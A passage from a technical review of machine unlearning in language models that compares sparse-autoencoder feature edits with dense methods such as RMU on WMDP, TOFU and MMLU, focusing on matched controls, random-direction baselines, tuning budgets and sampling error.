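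When the edit comes from training, even an identical setting can push unequally. Seo and Kim penalise the squared length of the activation's component in a chosen subspace, with weight $\lambda$. The gradient grows with the length of that component, so a subspace that carries more of the activation receives a larger push at the same $\lambda$. In one control they compensate with

$$\lambda_{\text{random}} = \lambda\,\sqrt{E_{\text{selected}} / E_{\text{random}}} ,$$

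where $E$ is the average squared length of the component. If the selected subspace carries 1.69 times as much, the random one gets 1.3 times the weight. Their actual factors ranged from 1.23 to 1.60. The formula equalises only the initial push, and retention may still differ at the end of training.

A method can also look better because it was tuned more. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that methods need very different settings to work. Under shared settings, many runs lost about as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The strongest methods did much better when the settings for each were searched separately. Separate searches are fair only if every method gets the same search budget. In one of its tests, *Forget What Comes Next* gives every method nine runs: three learning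 rates combined with three values of one other setting, or nine learning rates if the method has no other setting. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) matches the number of training steps and the batch size, and it leaves run-time methods out of its comparison of computing requirements.

A larger search also makes results look better by luck. If ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.1 points, the best of the ten will look about 1.7 points better than it is. The effect is smaller when the settings are scored on the same questions, because their errors are then correlated. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this bias.

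Finally, a fair comparison has to account for random seeds. When Zhou and colleagues repeated MAST with three seeds, the model answered 37, 37 and 41 of the 150 target questions correctly, a spread of 2.7 percentage points. A gap of that size between two single runs could come from the seeds alone.

### Random directions as a control

Random directions were used as a control before work on unlearning in language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained linear classifiers to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They then projected out the directions those classifiers used and repeated both steps until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. If BERT's predictions got worse, it might have relied on that property. But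 removing hundreds of directions could harm the model whatever those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Directions | Accuracy after random removal | Accuracy after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 738 | 12.31% | 7.05% |
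| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.75% | 94.21% |

Removing grammatical relations from BERT's activations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing as many random directions lowered it by 82, because little remains after removing 738 of 768 dimensions. The choice of directions accounts for only about 5 points, so the 87-point drop doesn't prove that BERT depends on grammatical relations. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points and the matching random removal lowered it by only 4, so the choice of directions explains most of that drop.

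Later work found that one random draw is not enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept a few random directions of a model's representation and found that three directions could match the full model's performance or fall far below it, depending on which three were drawn. Random directions can also have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story generation, one random steering vector lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. The chosen vectors still moved it by 18 to 24 points relative to the random one.

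A chosen direction that is no better than a random one still beats a single random draw half the time and beats all of three draws a quarter of the time. It takes 19 draws to bring the chance of beating them all by luck down to 5%. Fewer draws can be enough if their results are close together and the chosen direction's result is far outside their range.

The source of the random directions matters too. Seo and Kim draw some directions evenly from the whole activation space, to test whether suppressing any subspace of that size would have the same effect. They draw others at random from the SAE's dictionary, to test whether selecting features adds anything beyond the dictionary itself. The second control is needed because dictionary directions may already lie where activations are large.

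### A gated edit needs a gated control

Suppose a gate opens on 90% of forget questions and 5% of MMLU questions, and the edit behind it is so crude that the model can only guess. In the earlier example, with original scores of 44% and 58%, the results would be

$$0.1 \times 44 + 0.9 \times 25 = 26.9\%, \qquad 0.95 \times 58 + 0.05 \times 25 \approx 56.4\% .$$

The edit is purely destructive, but its forget score is lower than method A's and its MMLU score is nearly equal to method B's. Without the gate, the same edit would bring both scores to 25%.

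Comparing a gated sparse edit with an ungated dense edit therefore mostly tests the gate. To find out whether the sparse directions contribute anything, an experimenter has to apply the same gate to a dense edit, such as a difference of means. Both edits should act on the same inputs and tokens and be tuned to the same retention. Turani and colleagues use a gated refusal control for the same reason.

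Ordinary clamping also needs a control that keeps the trigger and changes the direction. It is not usually described as gated, but the selected features also determine when it acts. Farrell and colleagues ran a control of this kind using the directions of randomly chosen features. Using a dense direction with the same trigger would also test whether the SAE is useful for anything besides detection.

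### Four matched controls in one study

*Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) combines several matched controls in a study of weight pruning rather than activation editing. In their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), Chen and colleagues set to zero the weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text. They then measure how much forgotten knowledge returns, as a rise in extraction strength, when an attacker fine-tunes the model on forget and retain data.

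FRP might get a good result simply because it does more damage, forgets more deeply, removes more weights or moves the weights further than other methods. Chen and colleagues test each explanation. They compare FRP with RMU and with Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons. The figures below come from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors.

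| Held roughly equal | Rival | Utility: rival, FRP | Knowledge regained: rival, FRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | RMU | both about 0.45 | 0.228, 0.075 |
| Forgetting depth before the attack | RMU | 0.577, 0.408 | 0.644, 0.059 |
| Share of weights removed (5%) | Selective Pruning | 0.499, 0.315 | 0.144, 0.043 |
| Size of the weight change | Selective Pruning | 0.499, 0.366 | 0.144, 0.049 |

FRP regains less in every row, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the placement of the edit explains its advantage. But each control holds only one thing fixed. In the last three rows, FRP's utility is much lower, so damage to the model could also explain the result. The first row rules out that explanation for RMU but not for Selective Pruning, the closer rival.

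Their other results partly fill this gap. When FRP removes only 1% of the weights, its utility is 0.520 and its extraction strength on the forgotten authors is 0.107. Selective Pruning at 5% is worse on both, with 0.499 and 0.131. After a milder attack that uses only retain data, FRP regains 0.041 and Selective Pruning 0.069. FRP therefore keeps its lead even when its utility is slightly higher. But every run used the same random seed, so these results don't show how much the numbers would vary across seeds.

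Chen and colleagues also tested random noise, the weight-space counterpart of a random direction. They added it to Qwen2.5-14B until the weights had moved about 90% as far as FRP moved them. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 56.2% with noise and to 42.9% with FRP. After a fine-tuning attack, the noisy model's accuracy fell a little further. The noise had removed almost no knowledge that could return, so it would look more robust than FRP if the two were compared only by how much knowledge returned.

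### Sampling error

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error is 1.1 percentage points for WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions at 43% accuracy, and 2.2 points for 461 questions at 63%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the score on the smaller test is uncertain by more than 4 points in either direction.

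Errors in the retain score also affect the forget comparison. In the invented example, weakening method A raised its MMLU score by 5 points and its forget score by 10, so each MMLU point corresponded to about 2 points on the forget score. With 461 retain questions, the difference between two models that both score 57% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. That is equivalent to about 6.5 points on the forget score, more than the 4-point gap between B and the weakened A. With MMLU's full 14,042 questions, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, or about 1.2 on the forget score.

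These figures treat the two models' scores as independent. Both models usually answer the same questions, so they can be compared question by question, which often gives a much smaller error. For two lightly edited models, Seo and Kim report a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points for the difference in cybersecurity accuracy. Treating the scores as independent would give about ±3.1 points. Their interval reflects only the choice of questions, not variation between training seeds.

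Pairing results by question can change a conclusion. MAST lowered the target score from 45 to 37 out of 150, a drop of 5.3 percentage points with an unpaired standard error of 5.1. But when the answers are paired, eight changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If the edit had no effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and the probability of all eight going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 0.8%. This calculation treats the setting as fixed in advance, but of the four ranked subset sizes that Zhou and colleagues report at this strength, the chosen size of 96 matrices gave the most forgetting on these same 150 questions.

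Sampling error can also make it hard to match methods on retention. Seo and Kim aimed for an MMLU score 2 points below the original. For each method, they chose the setting that came closest on 1,029 validation questions, where a single score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Random directions scored 63.4%, 63.0%, 63.0%, 63.3% and 59.0% on these questions at five increasing strengths, so the first four settings were almost indistinguishable. The chosen settings for selected features and random directions differed by 1.5 points on the validation questions and by 3.0 points on the test. Seo and Kim had decided in advance to allow a gap of at most one point, so they reported that the match had failed.

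## Benchmark comparisons of sparse-feature and dense methods

Five groups have compared edits built from SAE features with RMU on WMDP. The first found that its sparse method did somewhat worse than RMU. The four later groups each proposed a new sparse method and reported that it outperformed RMU on at least one measure. All five used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model for which good SAEs were already public.

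| Study | Version of Gemma-2-2B | Forget questions | Retain questions | Settings: sparse method, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Chat | 522 on biology | 300 from four MMLU subjects | 12, 27 |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Base | 1,273 on biology | 725 from four MMLU subjects | A range of each |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Chat | 522 on biology, 275 on cybersecurity | 305 and 371 from four MMLU subjects | 48, 280 |
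| Wang and colleagues | Chat | 1,987 on cybersecurity | MMLU and two other tests | One listed for each |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Base, plus Llama-3.1-8B | Half of the biology and cybersecurity questions | MMLU biology or computer science, and all of MMLU | 200, 200 |

The counts of 522 and 275 are small because two of the groups kept only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. They filtered the MMLU questions in the same way. The original model therefore scores 100% on both sets, while a model that guesses scores 25%.

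### Clamping against RMU

In 2024, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 SAE features at layer 3. The strongest clamps lowered the biology score about as far as RMU did, but they did more damage to the model's answers on history, geography, computer science and human aging. On ordinary web text, however, clamping raised the prediction loss less than RMU did. The group concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve considerably for sparse edits to compete. The paper plots every setting, so readers can compare the methods at equal retention, although RMU was tested at more settings and so had more chances of finding a good one.

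Khoriaty and colleagues returned to the question in March 2025 with their stricter triggers for clamping. They ranked methods by a composite score that they call alignment,

$$R_{\text{retain}} \times (1 - R_{\text{forget}}),$$

where each $R$ is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the edit, capped at 1.

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
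| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest composite score, but it retains less than RMU. It lowered the hazardous score by 4.3 points more than RMU did, and the harmless score by 4.8 points more. Its composite lead of 0.016 is also well within sampling error. With 725 retain questions, the MMLU score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and a change of that size moves the composite by about 0.05.

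The group also used different data for the two methods, training RMU with Wikipedia as retain text but selecting SAE features with harmless biology texts. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their method's score slightly on subjects close to biology, such as human aging. They conclude only that the new methods perform comparably with RMU, which is the most these figures can support.

### A win for the gate

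Muhamed and colleagues matched retention much more closely when they tested their dynamic guardrails in April 2025. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. A model could therefore get at most three of the 305 retain questions wrong.

| Method | Biology questions still correct | Cybersecurity questions still correct |
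|---|---|---|
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 26.7% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Static clamping | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| Four other methods | 95% to 99% | 96% to 99% |

The other four methods were gradient ascent, NPO, SSD (which shrinks weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text) and SCRUB (which trains a copy of the model to differ from the original's outputs on forget text and match them elsewhere). The group chose every method's setting on the test questions, which favours methods with more settings to try. Extra tuning does not explain the result, though, because the guardrails had 48 settings, against 150 for static clamping and 280 for RMU.

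The gate explains much more. If the edit behind it merely left the model guessing, a gate that opened on 94% of the biology questions and 1% of the MMLU questions would produce

$$0.06 \times 100 + 0.94 \times 25 = 29.5\%, \qquad 0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 25 \approx 99.3\% .$$

These scores almost exactly match the reported 29.64% and 99.34%. A good detector followed by any sufficiently destructive edit could therefore explain the headline result, so the result is little evidence about the directions the edit uses.

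An ablation in the same paper supports this result. Static clamping on the same kind of features removed the biology knowledge at strengths above 100 but also lowered MMLU accuracy. Adding the gate kept MMLU above 99%. The new rule for selecting features lowered the biology score by 8% on average at equal clamp strength.

None of the rival methods had a separate gate. The SAE may still have helped as the detector, though GUARD-IT's gate does the same job without an SAE.

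The retain questions were also easy for a detector to tell apart from the forget questions. In the biology test, they covered history, geography, computer science and human aging. For the cybersecurity test, the group replaced computer science with biology, which removed the subject most likely to cause a false positive. An odd result on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, suggests that the gate may open on some ordinary conversations. The score rose from 7.36 to 7.78, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over five runs, but it would not have changed if the gate had stayed closed.

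Muhamed and colleagues also tested the guardrails on MUSE, a harder benchmark because its forget and retain texts resemble each other. Its news task draws both from BBC articles, while its books task uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget text and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain text. The model was first trained on these texts. On news, the guardrails lowered the score for forgotten facts from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for retained facts fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. On books, the forget score fell from 33.9 to 1.8 and the retain score rose slightly. Word-for-word memorization fell less, by about 44% in both tasks.

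So the gate can separate closely related texts, at least when the model has learned them recently. The comparison with other methods is weaker here because they all ran at a single learning rate. On news, neither RMU nor gradient ascent reached a useful operating point. RMU left 90% of the factual knowledge in place, and gradient ascent destroyed nearly everything, including the retained facts.

### Sparse features inside the training

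SSPU and CRISP resemble RMU more closely because they change the weights and have no separate gate. Wang and colleagues gave SSPU and RMU the same trainable weights, data, batches, random seed, learning rate, steering coefficient and retain weight. They measured retention with MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Version | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
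|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |
| One SAE feature, strength −200 | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0% | 0% |

SSPU's hazardous score is 3.22 points below RMU's at nearly the same MMLU score. But RMU's score was already only 2.13 points above the 25% expected by chance, and a drop below chance does not indicate further forgetting, so at most 2.13 of the 3.22 points can represent additional forgetting. With 1,987 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The paper also reports a 2.88% advantage in average utility for SSPU, but the three retain scores in its table average 48.70 for SSPU and 47.64 for RMU, a relative gain of 2.2%.

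When the group rewrote the questions as jailbreaks, such as role play or stories, SSPU led RMU by 2.83 points. That lead is no larger than the one on the plain questions, so the test provides no evidence of extra resistance to jailbreaks.

The sparse baseline in this study was weak. It added a large multiple of a single feature's direction to the activations, apparently whether or not the feature was active, and the resulting model answered no TruthfulQA or GSM8K questions correctly. In experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, static clamping with several features kept 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. The baseline's failure therefore provides little evidence about sparse run-time edits in general.

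The comparison between SSPU and RMU is more informative because the two methods are so similar, but each has only one listed setting and one seed. The settings that suit SSPU may not be the best for RMU, and a second seed could change a gap of this size.

CRISP has had the most careful test. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings each for CRISP, RMU and a third method, ELM, which trains a model to respond to the unwanted topic as it would to a harmless alternative. They chose settings on one half of the questions and reported scores on the other half. They also tested the models on harmless questions from the same field. Each cell below lists scores for the original model, RMU and CRISP, in that order. Fluency runs from 0 to 2.

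| Model and topic | Hazardous questions (%) | Harmless questions, same field (%) | All of MMLU (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 68.3, 34.5, 30.9 | 76.8, 67.8, 74.1 | 61.2, 59.5, 60.3 | 1.24, 0.56, 0.77 |
| Gemma, biology | 55.3, 27.8, 29.7 | 55.3, 48.8, 54.5 | 46.3, 42.8, 46.3 | 1.07, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 41.0, 33.7, 29.4 | 54, 55, 53 | 61.2, 61.2, 58.9 | 1.27, 0.68, 1.14 |
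| Gemma, cybersecurity | 33.9, 28.7, 27.3 | 39, 36, 38 | 46.3, 44.8, 46.3 | 1.05, 0.64, 0.81 |

For biology on Llama, CRISP beat RMU on every measure, so it ranks higher regardless of how much weight forgetting gets. On Gemma, RMU's hazardous score was 1.9 points lower, but it lost 5.7 more points on harmless biology. The retain tests are small, with about 230 biology questions, so the 6.4-point gap on Llama is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The plots of all 200 settings make the result more convincing because CRISP has the better frontier on both models.

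In cybersecurity, all three methods had similar frontiers on Llama, and CRISP and RMU were about equal on Gemma. The computer science test has only 100 questions, so a one-point difference is a single answer. The group also tried removing knowledge of Harry Potter. CRISP had the better overall score on Gemma (49.3 against 41.6), and RMU did on Llama (58.0 against 53.8).

The paper's headline figure, a lead of 5 to 34 points over earlier methods in biology, should be read with more caution than the accuracy scores. It is based on an overall score, the harmonic mean of five measures, two of which rate the model's writing. For Llama on biology, CRISP scored 60.1 and RMU 52.5. With CRISP's fluency score and its own other scores unchanged, RMU would have scored 58.5.

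So most of that lead comes from fluency, which CRISP protects with a loss term that RMU lacks. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the sentences for that term and the test prompts, and it also graded the fluency of the answers. The extra term may well account for much of the fluency gain, whatever the sparse features contribute. It is less likely to explain the better accuracy on harmless biology.

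### How strong was RMU?

RMU was the main comparison method in each study, but its results on the same small model, Gemma-2-2B, varied greatly. The table below gives the share of above-chance hazardous knowledge that each method removed from this model and the change in the model's MMLU score in points. The MMLU changes are not fully comparable because the studies used different questions.

| Study and topic | RMU | New method |
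|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, biology | 81%, MMLU +1.2 | Refusal Clamp: 94%, MMLU −3.6 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, biology | 67%, MMLU −0.5 | Dynamic guardrails: 94%, MMLU −0.7 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, cybersecurity | 16%, MMLU −0.8 | Dynamic guardrails: 98%, MMLU −0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, cybersecurity | 83%, MMLU −0.8 | SSPU: 100%, MMLU −1.3 |
| Ashuach and colleagues, biology | 91%, MMLU −3.5 | CRISP: 85%, MMLU 0.0 |
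| Ashuach and colleagues, cybersecurity | 59%, MMLU −1.5 | CRISP: 75%, MMLU 0.0 |

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the 16% to the small amount of cybersecurity text, which they think gradient-based methods use inefficiently. But Wang and colleagues also used WMDP's cybersecurity text on the same chat model, and RMU removed 83%.

The difference in test questions cannot easily explain this. The 275 filtered questions are about 14% of the full set. If the RMU model that scored 27.13% on the full set had answered 88% of those 275 correctly, it would have scored only about 17% on the rest, far below what guessing would give.

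A likelier cause is the learning rate. The 280 RMU settings covered many steering coefficients and retain weights but only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, and Ashuach and colleagues settled on 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ after a search on the same model family. At a higher learning rate, RMU might have fallen below the 99% floor, so the guardrails could still have won, but probably by much less than 61 points.

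### SAEBench's unlearning score

Those five studies compare whole unlearning methods, whereas *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs, with unlearning as one of its eight tests. The unlearning test applies static clamping to each SAE and varies how often a feature may be active on retain text, how many features are clamped, and how strongly. It uses WMDP's biology questions and unrelated MMLU subjects.

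The benchmark scores each SAE by the lowest WMDP accuracy it reaches at any setting that keeps MMLU accuracy above 99% of its original level. Lower WMDP accuracy gives a better score. The MMLU cutoff prevents an SAE from scoring well by damaging the model's general abilities, but it also means that one or two MMLU answers can change the score considerably. With 300 MMLU questions, a setting that gets two wrong and lowers WMDP accuracy to 60% counts, while one that gets four wrong and lowers it to 30% does not.

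SAEBench's unlearning score can rank SAEs trained on the same model and layer if everyone applies the same edit and tries the same settings. The benchmark's page on the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, *SAEBench* (2024), warns that most of its tests are meant only for comparing SAEs on the same model. The score cannot show whether SAEs beat RMU, because the benchmark does not include RMU.

The charts include a dense baseline that treats the principal components of the activations as if they were SAE features. But these components are active on a large share of tokens, so a filter that rejects features active on more than 1% of retain text would reject nearly all of them. This makes them a weak baseline on this test.

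Even among SAEs, the unlearning ranking may not be informative. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design in the benchmark, lose to newer designs on five of the eight tests but do about as well on unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues point out that strongly altering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. A good unlearning score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has isolated the concept. Only one of the existing unlearning test sets was usable, because Gemma-2-2B had too little knowledge of the material in the others.

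Nobody seems to have measured how noisy SAEBench's unlearning score is. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six other SAEBench tests but left out unlearning because it needs a chat model. Chanin advises against using two of the six because they are too unreliable. When the SAEs were variants of one design, the highest-scoring variant on several of the tests was different for each of three training seeds. The unlearning score could be noisier or less noisy than these tests.

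### Other arguments for sparse methods

Besides citing benchmark scores, researchers who favour sparse edits argue that one can inspect such an edit before using it. Ashuach and colleagues list the features that CRISP suppresses, and most of them fit the topic, such as features for viral infections in mammals or the spread of disease. Two of the ten listed for one layer of Gemma seem off-topic because their automatic labels mention flowers and financial crises. However, the "flower" feature is also active on text about viral replication, and the "crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism.

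RMU's random vector cannot be inspected the way sparse features can. However, inspection found mixed features here, and suppressing a mixed feature could also affect harmless text. Even a correct label would not establish what the edit removes, as *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* showed with the French feature.

A second argument for sparse methods is that they need little data. The guardrails kept the biology score below 40% when Muhamed and colleagues cut the forget and retain texts to as little as a fifth of their original size. They then used no texts and chose 20 features for each topic by searching Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity". This version still beat RMU and static clamping. But they could not calibrate the gate without retain text, so they tried nine thresholds and reported the best, which were 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity.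 Someone without test questions would not have known which threshold to choose. Still, being able to pick features by name seems to be an advantage of a labelled dictionary, since a dense direction needs example texts.

The third argument is that guardrails handle repeated removal requests better. A company may have to remove new material every month, and each round of training can damage the model further. In a test with four successive batches of news articles, the guardrails maintained their balance between forgetting and retention, while gradient-based methods deteriorated quickly. Each new batch can be used either to update the guardrails' feature statistics or to add newly selected features to the existing list.

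This stability probably comes from leaving the weights unchanged, so damage from successive requests cannot build up in them. A dense edit made at run time would have the same advantage, but CRISP would not, because it trains the weights. Similarly, the guardrails need little computation because they don't use gradients, and GUARD-IT doesn't use them either.

A benchmark win shows that a whole method, with its particular gate, losses, layers and tuning, works on a given test. CRISP, for example, differs from RMU in at least four ways: it targets selected features, acts on many layers, trains a LoRA correction and protects fluency with an extra loss. Any of these could have produced its lead in biology. Experiments that change one part at a time are needed to find out which one did.

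## Experiments with matched dense and random directions

Experimenters can test what sparse features contribute by replacing them with other directions and keeping the rest of the method the same. Farrell and colleagues did this with clamping in 2024 and found that the selected directions mattered on Gemma-2-2B but not on Gemma-2B. Several studies from 2026 make similar replacements with more controls, in language models and image generators.

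### Selected features and random subspaces in a diffusion language model

Seo and Kim made the swap with trained edits on LLaDA-8B, the model that writes by filling in masked text. They used SAEs with 65,536 features at layers 16, 24 and 30. At each layer they ranked the features by average squared strength on cybersecurity text minus the same average on general text, and took the top 64. The dictionary directions of these features span a 64-dimensional subspace. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace at layer $\ell$, the training loss is

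$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|Q_\ell^{\top} h_\ell\|^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} .$$

The first term shrinks the part of each activation that lies in the subspace, and the second protects general text and MMLU answers. The controls change only $Q_\ell$, using either 64 random SAE features or 64 Gaussian directions drawn evenly from the whole 4,096-dimensional activation space.

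Seo and Kim trained at five strengths. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, then on MMLU. The original model scores 43.03 and 64.61.

| $\lambda$ | Selected SAE features | Gaussian directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 38.00, 63.25 | 38.10, 63.96 |
| 0.05 | 34.17, 62.74 | 36.64, 63.36 |
| 0.1 | 33.77, 62.08 | 35.38, 62.71 |
| 0.2 | 26.82, 60.34 | 32.36, 62.19 |
| 0.4 | 25.36, 54.10 | 25.87, 58.22 |

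At every strength, the selected features lowered both scores more than the Gaussian directions did. The gap in forgetting was largest at $\lambda = 0.2$, at 5.5 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.9). At that strength, random SAE features fell between the two, averaging 30.2% and 61.7% over three draws.

Most of this advantage disappears when the two are compared at equal retention. Gaussian directions at 0.05 beat selected features at 0.025 on both scores, and Gaussian directions at 0.2 beat selected features at 0.1 on both. Selected features at 0.05 score 1.2 points lower on cybersecurity than Gaussian directions at 0.1 with the same MMLU score, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The selected features look best at 0.2, where they score 26.82% on cybersecurity and 60.34% on MMLU. Linear interpolation between the last two Gaussian settings gives about 29.3% on cybersecurity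 at that MMLU score.

At that strength, however, the model mostly stops answering. When Seo and Kim had it write answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, it wrote nothing on 91 with selected features and on 90 with Gaussian directions, while the original model always wrote something. The multiple-choice score does not reflect this because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The median combined probability of those letters was 98% in the original model and less than half a percent in both edited ones. With selected features, the model ranked the correct letter first on 27 of the 100 questions but wrote nothing on 24 of those 27. Even at $\lambda = 0.025$, about three in ten answers were empty with either kind of direction.

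Random directions also produce some selective forgetting. With them, at $\lambda = 0.2$, scores fell by 10.7 points on cybersecurity, 2.4 on MMLU and less than 2 on WMDP's biology questions, and did not fall on its chemistry questions. Gaussian directions contain no information about cybersecurity, so the selectivity must come from the training data, as it does with RMU's random target. Since a method of this kind can produce selective forgetting with any directions, less of the selectivity can be attributed to the features.

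### Why selected features can cost more

A mismatch between the selection rule and the penalty may explain the extra MMLU loss. Let $u$ be a feature's dictionary direction. Suppose forget text has the activation $2u$ and retain text has $-3u$. An SAE sets negative strengths to zero, so the feature has strength 2 on forget text and 0 on retain text, which makes it look perfectly specific to forget text. But the penalty acts on the squared component along $u$, which is 4 for forget text and 9 for retain text. The edit therefore shrinks a direction that retain text uses more than forget text does.

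Seo and Kim checked for this on texts they had not used for selection, at an early, a middle and a late stage of the model's filling-in process. The selected features were more active on forget text at all three stages. The raw component in their subspace was larger on retain text at the early and middle stages, and larger on forget text at the late stage.

Seo and Kim also tested whether the edit should use different features at the early and late stages. The feature sets selected at the two stages shared only 14% to 26% of their combined members, compared with 49% to 54% for two selections at the same stage from resampled texts. But using each stage's own features barely helped. When they assigned the features to the wrong stages, the cybersecurity score changed by 0.7 points or less, with intervals that included zero.

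### Three training seeds and a new SAE

A second experiment repeated the comparison over three training seeds at $\lambda = 0.025$, with about half as many updates. It also included Gaussian directions with a penalty strengthened to match the initial push of the selected features. The last column is the number of cybersecurity points lost divided by the number of MMLU points lost. The ± figures are standard deviations over the seeds.

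| Directions | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.02 | 64.61 | – |
| Selected SAE features | 41.17 ± 0.64 | 63.64 ± 0.21 | 1.9 |
| Random SAE features | 42.52 ± 0.21 | 63.64 ± 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian | 41.10 ± 0.12 | 63.52 ± 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian, matched push | 40.52 ± 0.13 | 63.34 ± 0.05 | 2.0 |

The selected SAE features produced nearly four times as much forgetting as random SAE features for the same drop in MMLU. But plain Gaussian directions did as well as the selected features, and matched directions produced more forgetting with a slightly larger drop in MMLU. If Seo and Kim had used only the random-feature control, they would have concluded that selecting features made the edit more selective.

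These differences are small, and the seeds cover only part of the uncertainty because all runs with random directions reused a single draw of each kind. Of the two controls, random SAE features caused more forgetting than Gaussian directions at $\lambda = 0.2$ but less in the three-seed test. The experiment provides little evidence about RMU or the three other existing methods, because they left the cybersecurity score within half a point of its original value at the settings used.

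Seo and Kim then trained a new SAE at layer 16 alone and got the opposite result. Selected features at $\lambda = 0.025$ lowered the cybersecurity score by 2.8 points to 40.21% and lowered MMLU to 63.72%. Matched Gaussian directions at $\lambda = 0.1$ lowered the cybersecurity score by only 0.4 points to 42.61%, with almost the same MMLU score, 63.66%. Random SAE features at $\lambda = 0.1$ scored 41.39% on cybersecurity and 63.83% on MMLU.

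This run used a single seed, and the researchers had already seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. The forgetting also did not appear in written answers. Under lenient marking, the model with selected features got 10 of 25 cybersecurity questions right, as many as the original, while the model with matched Gaussian directions got 8. That difference means nothing with so few questions, but it doesn't support the multiple-choice result either. The run is still a reason not to generalise from the three-seed test, because changing the SAE and layers was enough to reverse the order.

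### The same edit with differently trained dictionaries

If selected features sometimes perform no better than random directions, the cause may be how the SAE was trained. Zehavi and colleagues tested this by changing how the dictionary was obtained while keeping the edit fixed. They ran small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on TOFU, with 10% of the authors to forget. They applied every dictionary at the same layer (the fourth from the end) and the same token positions, with the same rules for selecting and subtracting features.

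One dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older technique that approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts and has no sparsity objective. The others were a standard SAE, an SAE with the contrastive loss added, and SCALPEL, which also splits the dictionary into shared and target blocks. RMU and Gradient Difference served as references that train the weights. Each dictionary method had a budget of 25 tuning trials per model, and each reference had 20. The tuning score was

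$$\text{margin} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{retain}} + P_{\text{holdout}}) - P_{\text{forget}} ,$$

where each $P$ is the average probability of the true answers on one set of questions. The best margins were as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
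| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

A ruined model that assigns every true answer a probability of zero has a margin of zero, so NMF's best settings were hardly better than ruining the model. The standard SAE did only slightly better on Qwen and Llama, but it reached a margin of 0.313 on Gemma, so standard training does not always fail this badly. With the contrastive loss, the same edit reached RMU's level on all three models.

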